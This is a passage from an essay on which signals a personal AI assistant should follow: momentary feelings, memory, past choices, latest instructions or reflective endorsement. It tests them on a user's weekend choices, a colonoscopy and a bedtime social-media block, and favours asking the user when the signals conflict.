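An assistant can give weight to memory and still value momentary experience if it counts remembering as part of experience. Read makes this point about the symphony, since the disappointed listener will keep reliving the disappointment. Over the four hours, Ana's video scores 4 point-hours higher than the walk. If thinking about the walk lifts her mood by 2 points for five minutes, each recollection adds about 0.17 point-hours, and she would need 24 of them to close the gap, assuming she never thinks about the video again. Someone who looked through their hill photos every week would reach 24 in under six months. Kahneman said on Conversations with Tyler that he almost never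 went back to photographs, so he would gain much less from the same walk. A life-log could show how often Ana opens her photos.

A harder objection is that an assistant could improve how people remember their lives without improving the lives themselves, for example by ending every outing with a dessert. Defenders of memory can reply that people want to be satisfied with the life they really led. That is plausible, but it replaces memory with an informed judgment about the facts, which is closer to reflective endorsement. Kahneman's own reason for changing his mind also points toward reflective endorsement, since he was troubled that his theory of well-being did not match what people wanted for themselves. People also want different things. When the behavioral scientist Paul Dolan surveyed a few hundred students at the London School of Economics, about 60% said they would choose life satisfaction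 over day-to-day happiness, and 40% the reverse.

### Choices

The older argument for deferring to people's choices is that they generally know what is good for them. Kahneman and colleagues think the evidence has weakened this argument, because even people with normal memories choose avoidable pain. They say this does not justify paternalism, and that its opponents have better arguments, such as the value of freedom and the risk that those with coercive power will abuse it.

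The second argument builds on those reasons:

1. Adults are entitled to run their own lives, including badly.
2. Their choices show how they want to run them.
3. Respecting them therefore means acting on what they choose, whatever they feel at the time or remember later.

Experiments on human error cannot refute this version of the argument. Its weak point is the second premise, because people's choices often conflict. For example, Ana tells her assistant on Fridays to plan a Saturday walk, but on Saturdays she usually picks the video.

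In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to handle such conflicts. Their method covers every situation in which a person chooses, including details such as the time of day or how the options are arranged. It ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Before applying this test, an analyst may discard choices where there is good evidence that the person misunderstood the options. The man with two toasters is an easy case. He is indifferent because he doesn't know about the shock, so we should discard his indifference and see what he picks once somebody tells him.

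Ana is a harder case. She picks the walk on two Saturdays out of ten, so on the full record neither option ranks above the other. Discarding some of her choices might break the tie, but that requires evidence that she misunderstood the options. Her Friday requests would be suspect if she made them while picturing only the view from the top. If she is merely tired on Saturdays, she understands both options, and those choices have to stay in the record.

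Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a deeper objection in 2016. Behavioral welfare economics studies how to judge people's welfare when their choices are inconsistent, and much of it tries to work out what they would choose if they made no errors. Infante and his co-authors argue that this assumes a rational chooser with consistent preferences inside each person, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one. For example, a cafeteria customer might take the cake when it is at the front of the display and the fruit when the fruit is at the front. Even if the customer reasons perfectly and has all the relevant facts, seeing the cake first may still make it more appealing. This involves no mistake in reasoning, so correcting errors would not reveal a consistent preference between the two.

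Bernheim and Rangel's method can withstand this objection because it discards only choices based on misunderstandings and doesn't need to find an inner chooser. However, it often gives no answer. Sugden thinks we should care about people's opportunities instead of ranking outcomes for them. Ana's assistant could follow that advice by packing her rucksack and lining up a video on Friday night. But even this isn't neutral, because it removes an obstacle that has been keeping her at home.

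*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people's preferences also adapt to the opportunities available to them. Someone who has never had a free weekend may have stopped wanting one, and an assistant that deferred to their choices would help keep their weekends full.

### Forecasts and instructions

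When Ana says "Plan a walk, I'll love it", she makes a forecast and gives an instruction. The evidence suggests that the assistant should treat the forecast with caution. But people have the authority to decide how to use their own time and money, they exercise it by telling others what to do on their behalf, and they don't lose it by being poor forecasters. If that is right, the assistant should plan the walk even if it expects Ana to be disappointed.

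An accurate prediction of what Ana would say does not have the same authority as her actual answer. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects to personalized AI advisors for this reason. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) quotes his remark that such a system "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Even if an assistant is 95% sure that Ana would turn down a job in Leeds, she has not made that decision if the assistant declines the offer for her.

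An instruction is hard to defer to when it rests on a false belief. If Ana asks for a walk along a path, not knowing that a landslide has closed it, following her instruction would defeat its purpose. The assistant can tell her about the landslide and then do what she says. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sets a minimum standard for handling false beliefs, called epistemic integrity. Over time, the assistant should not increase the factual errors in the beliefs that shape its user's preferences. The standard applies only to matters of fact and excludes moral disagreement.

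A prediction about feelings falls somewhere in between. If Ana rated the first hour of each of her last six climbs as the worst of the day, it seems fair for the assistant to mention this once. Telling her that she doesn't really like walking would go too far.

Authority also doesn't settle which instruction to follow when the same person gives two that conflict. Ana says "walk" on Friday and "video" on Saturday morning, and she has equal authority on both days.

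### Reflective endorsement

Reflective endorsement looks like the natural tiebreaker:

1. Each of the other signals can mislead in ways that the person would recognize as a mistake.
2. Their considered judgment, with the facts and their own aims in view, can correct such mistakes.
3. That judgment should therefore decide when the other signals conflict.

Kanwal and Tran turn this idea into a constraint on AI systems. In slightly simplified notation, an assistant's way of acting is acceptable only if

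D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, including what the assistant did, and θ_T is the person's state of mind at time T, when they look back. D measures their dissatisfaction, which is high if they would have preferred another readily available course of events. ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

Whether the assistant acted acceptably depends on T, the time of evaluation. Suppose it books the walk, and we ask Ana at four different times how much she wishes it hadn't, from 0 to 10. She says 7 on the climb, 0 at the summit, 2 the next morning when her knees hurt, and 1 a month later. If ε is 1.5, booking the walk was acceptable as judged at the summit or a month later, but not as judged on the climb or the next morning. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this dependence and mention two alternatives, requiring approval throughout a period or adding up regret over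 time with a discount. The first would rule out the walk and probably the video too, since Ana wishes after watching it that she had gone out. The second would require someone to choose the discount.

An assistant could avoid all regret about its own actions by never acting. Carroll and colleagues earlier proposed that a system may act only if every version of the person's values rates the result at least as highly as inaction. Kanwal and Tran expect that such a system would often do nothing, which they see as the proposal's weakness. For Ana, inaction would mean a video on eight Saturdays out of ten.

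Events before T can also change the verdict. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with. Ana might approve of the walk partly because she went. Kanwal and Tran add a limit on the assistant's influence to stop it from gaining approval by changing its user's preferences. The designer compares how the person's preferences are likely to develop with the assistant and without it, or with another baseline such as a human tutor, and caps the difference. This would restrain an assistant that soothed someone out of wanting to eat healthily. But nobody can observe how Ana would have developed without an assistant, so the comparison would rest on a model of her.

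Lang examines the same difficulty in advisors that try to help people become who they want to be. Such an advisor would keep two models, one of the user as they are and one of their aspirational self, and give whatever advice was most likely to narrow the gap. Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian whose host offers a meat dish. The advisor reminds the user of their ideals, and the user replies that these aren't their ideals at all. There are three possible explanations:

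- The advisor's models were wrong.
- The user's values have changed.
- The user still holds the old values but is making excuses.

An assistant that always sticks to its old model of the user will miss real changes in the user's values, but one that always accepts the user's latest statement will indulge every excuse. Lang suggests listening for whether the user says they "never" held a value, which points to a bad model, or "no longer" hold it, which points to a change. Excuses can take either form. If the user feels they have betrayed themselves, that is some evidence of an excuse, though Lang warns that it isn't proof. Huckleberry Finn felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, even though he was right to help him.

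Lang proposes that the advisor and the user reason together. The advisor starts from the values the user has endorsed after deliberation, but either can challenge them, and each has to give reasons. A sudden, important change of values with little to explain it needs more justification than a small one. The advisor may refuse to update its model of the user until it hears a good reason, but it may not veto what the user does.

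This is the most practical account of reflective endorsement among these proposals, but it has drawbacks. Few people will want to defend a change of heart to an assistant during dinner. Lang also acknowledges that users may trust the advisor's account of them more than they should, and that a false description may then become true because they believe it. Lang recommends that the advisor, by default, stick to facts and do little to persuade.

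### Norms for the role of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for the right signal. They argue that preferences can't be the target for a general-purpose assistant because they change over time, depend on context and are often incomplete. Combining the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves would require weights that nobody knows how to set. They propose that an assistant instead follow standards suited to its role, much as we expect certain conduct from a good doctor or lawyer whatever the client wants.

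They suggest four marks of a good assistant. It doesn't assume it knows what the person wants, or that a preference from one setting carries over to another. It accepts that some choices are hard and that it may have no basis for ranking the options, and it helps the person make an informed decision without trying to optimize their life. It respects the values behind the person's requests and leaves room for those values to change. It also considers other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and would refuse to help.

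In the second case, the walk and the video are good in ways that can't be compared, so Ana may have no hidden preference for her answer to reveal. By asking, the assistant would be giving her a chance to decide how she wants to spend her Saturdays.

An assistant that follows these standards still has to learn Ana's values in order to respect them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, but keep learning what a user prefers separate from learning how to help. In response to the objection that the standards are vague, they note that developers already train models on people's judgments of whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful. Those judgments are about how an assistant should behave, not what the rater personally wants. They leave the content of the standards for society to negotiate. They also see nothing wrong with maximizing a single score in narrow tasks such as buying groceries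 or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality.

Society's standards could also become a source of paternalism. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to help people flourish, but warn against systems with hidden values that nudge everyone toward the same way of life. They distinguish guidance that a user has authorized, which helps the user live up to their own goals, from guidance toward goals somebody else has set. They also think people who just want their instructions carried out should be able to have that.

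### Following one signal everywhere

These arguments suggest three kinds of rule, which we can try out on three cases. The first case is Ana's Saturdays.

In the second, Ana needs a colonoscopy. The standard procedure will take 20 minutes, with discomfort averaging 4 out of 10, peaking at 8 and ending at 6. The doctor could add three minutes at a level of 2, like the milder ending in the randomized trial. This raises the total discomfort from 80 to 86 but lowers the peak-end score from 7 to 5.

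In the third case, Ana makes a New Year's resolution to stay off social media after 10 p.m. She asks the assistant to block it on her phone and not to give in if she changes her mind. At 10:40 one night, she tells it to lift the block.

The simplest rule is to pick one signal and always follow it:

| Signal | Saturday | Colonoscopy | Wednesday, 10:40 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | Video | Shorter version | Lift the block if scrolling feels better than what she would do instead |
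| Remembered utility | Walk under the peak-end rule, video under the plain average | Longer version | No clear answer |
| Past choices | Video | No record to go on | Lift the block if she usually scrolls at that hour |
| Latest instruction | Walk on Friday, video on Saturday | Whatever she last asked for | Lift the block |
| Reflective endorsement | Walk, if her wish survives reflection | Whichever she approves once she knows the trade-off | Keep the block, if she stands by the resolution |

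An assistant that follows a fixed rule is predictable and needs to ask few questions, but every such rule fails in some cases. If it maximized total utility, it would overrule Ana's stated wishes for the sake of her feelings, which is paternalistic. If it followed her past choices, it would treat her lapses as a guide to how it should act. If it always followed the latest instruction, it would be useless to anyone who wants help with self-control.

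Reflective endorsement gives the most attractive answers in the table, but it could be the most intrusive standard if the assistant infers what Ana would endorse without asking her. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that people can justify almost any coercion by claiming to serve someone's "real" self. An assistant would be doing this on a small scale if it refused to play a video because the "real" Ana prefers hills.

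### Choosing the signal by type of decision

The second rule uses different signals for different decisions. An assistant might use momentary affect for short episodes with no further purpose, past choices for groceries, and reflective endorsement for careers, relationships and resolutions. Kahneman's distinction between short-term and long-term decisions supports a rule like this, as does Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that simple scores can be acceptable in narrow tasks.

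This rule handles the resolution well, because that is plainly a matter for endorsement. The colonoscopy is harder. It is a short, unpleasant episode, so the rule favors the version with the least total discomfort. But the procedure is meant to find disease early, and in the randomized trial patients were somewhat more likely to come back for another one after the longer version. If a better memory made Ana more likely to return, the choice would become a health decision, and the longer version would be worth its six extra points of discomfort.

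Relying on the doctor's impressions would not help much, because observers neglect duration too. Kahneman and colleagues report that in their first hospital study, doctors' opinions on whether a patient should have had more anesthetic were almost unrelated to the procedure's length (a correlation of .05).

Whether Ana gets the video or the walk depends on how the assistant categorizes her Saturdays. One Saturday is entertainment, so her feelings should decide and she gets the video. But fifty Saturdays a year are part of how she lives, so her considered judgment should decide and she may get the walk. Whoever writes the categories makes this choice before Ana has said anything, and she may never find out. This is a form of paternalism that is harder to notice than overruling her openly. A designer could reduce it by showing her the categories and letting her move decisions between them, though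 most people leave default settings alone.

### Asking when signals disagree

Under the third rule, the assistant asks the person when signals conflict, and follows their current instruction until they answer. It does not try to work out which signal is right in general.

On a Friday, the assistant might tell Ana that she usually picks the video and enjoys most of it, but often says afterwards that she wishes she had walked, and ask what she would like to do about Saturdays. If she says "walk", it plans a walk. If she then asks for a video the next morning, it plays one without arguing. Under Lang's distinction between acting and updating, the assistant should follow her instruction that day, but it doesn't have to conclude from one lazy morning that she has given up on walking. It can raise the matter again at a quieter time, but should drop it if she says she is happy with her Saturdays.

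Before the colonoscopy, the assistant would explain to Ana that she could choose three more minutes of mild discomfort, which would probably make her memory of the procedure a little less unpleasant. The doctors in the trial did not tell patients about the extra minutes. That may have been necessary for the research, but an assistant working for the patient has no such reason to withhold the information. We don't know whether the effect on memory would be as large in patients who expected it. If Ana agreed to the longer version and then asked the doctor to stop, her later instruction would stand, because patients can generally withdraw their consent to medical procedures.

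Ana's resolution is the hardest case for this rule. If "current instruction" means the most recent one, the block ends the first time she asks to lift it, but she asked for the block because she expected to make that request. If the assistant always refuses, it creates the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues warn about, and at 10:40 she might need to reach a friend in trouble who only uses Instagram.

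A workable compromise is to let people authorize the assistant to delay their requests but not to refuse them. In January, the assistant would ask Ana how she wants it to respond when she weakens. She might choose a reminder of her reasons and a ten-minute wait. If she still wanted the block lifted after that, the assistant would lift it. She could cancel the arrangement at any time before 10 p.m. This fits Laukkonen and colleagues' idea of authorized guidance, because she sets the terms and can withdraw them. It also fits Lang's view that a person's aspirations include how they want to achieve them, as with someone who wants to lose 20 pounds but not in one month. The compromise will sometimes fail, because on some nights Ana will wait the ten minutes and then scroll until 1 a.m.

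The main cost of this rule is the number of questions. If an assistant makes 30 small decisions a day and the signals conflict in one out of five, it would ask six questions a day, or about 2,200 a year. People would soon ignore them or tap whichever answer came first. It should therefore ask only when

p × g × n > c

where p is the chance that the answer will change its plan, g is how much better the new plan would be each time, n is the number of occasions the answer will cover, and c is the cost of interrupting. Suppose c is 0.2 points. A question about Saturdays, with p at 0.3, g at 2 and n at 40, is worth 24 points. A question about which of two soups to order, with the same p but g at 0.1 and n at 1, is worth 0.03. There is some circularity here, because estimating g means deciding which signal measures the improvement. For most decisions that won't matter, since the two sides of the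 inequality will be far apart.

Questions also influence people. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that stated preferences depend on how a question is worded and on whether people choose, rate or price the options. "Would you like to get outdoors more?" and "Are you happy with your Saturdays?" could lead Ana to different plans. The assistant could vary its wording and check whether her answer changes, though it would have to ask more questions.

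Sometimes the user will have given neither an answer nor an instruction. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a system unsure what someone wants should keep that person's options open. For Ana, that might mean checking the weather and packing the rucksack, but not buying a train ticket she can't return. The rule also needs the limit that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues place on any assistant, since a user's current instruction may be to harm someone else.

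This rule will still fail some people. If Ana keeps choosing the video and regretting it, the assistant will keep playing it, with an occasional question and an offer to call a friend who walks. A more forceful assistant might get her to walk up the hill, and might even make her happier. But it would also push a user who really wanted to stay on the sofa, because it could not tell the two apart from the log alone.
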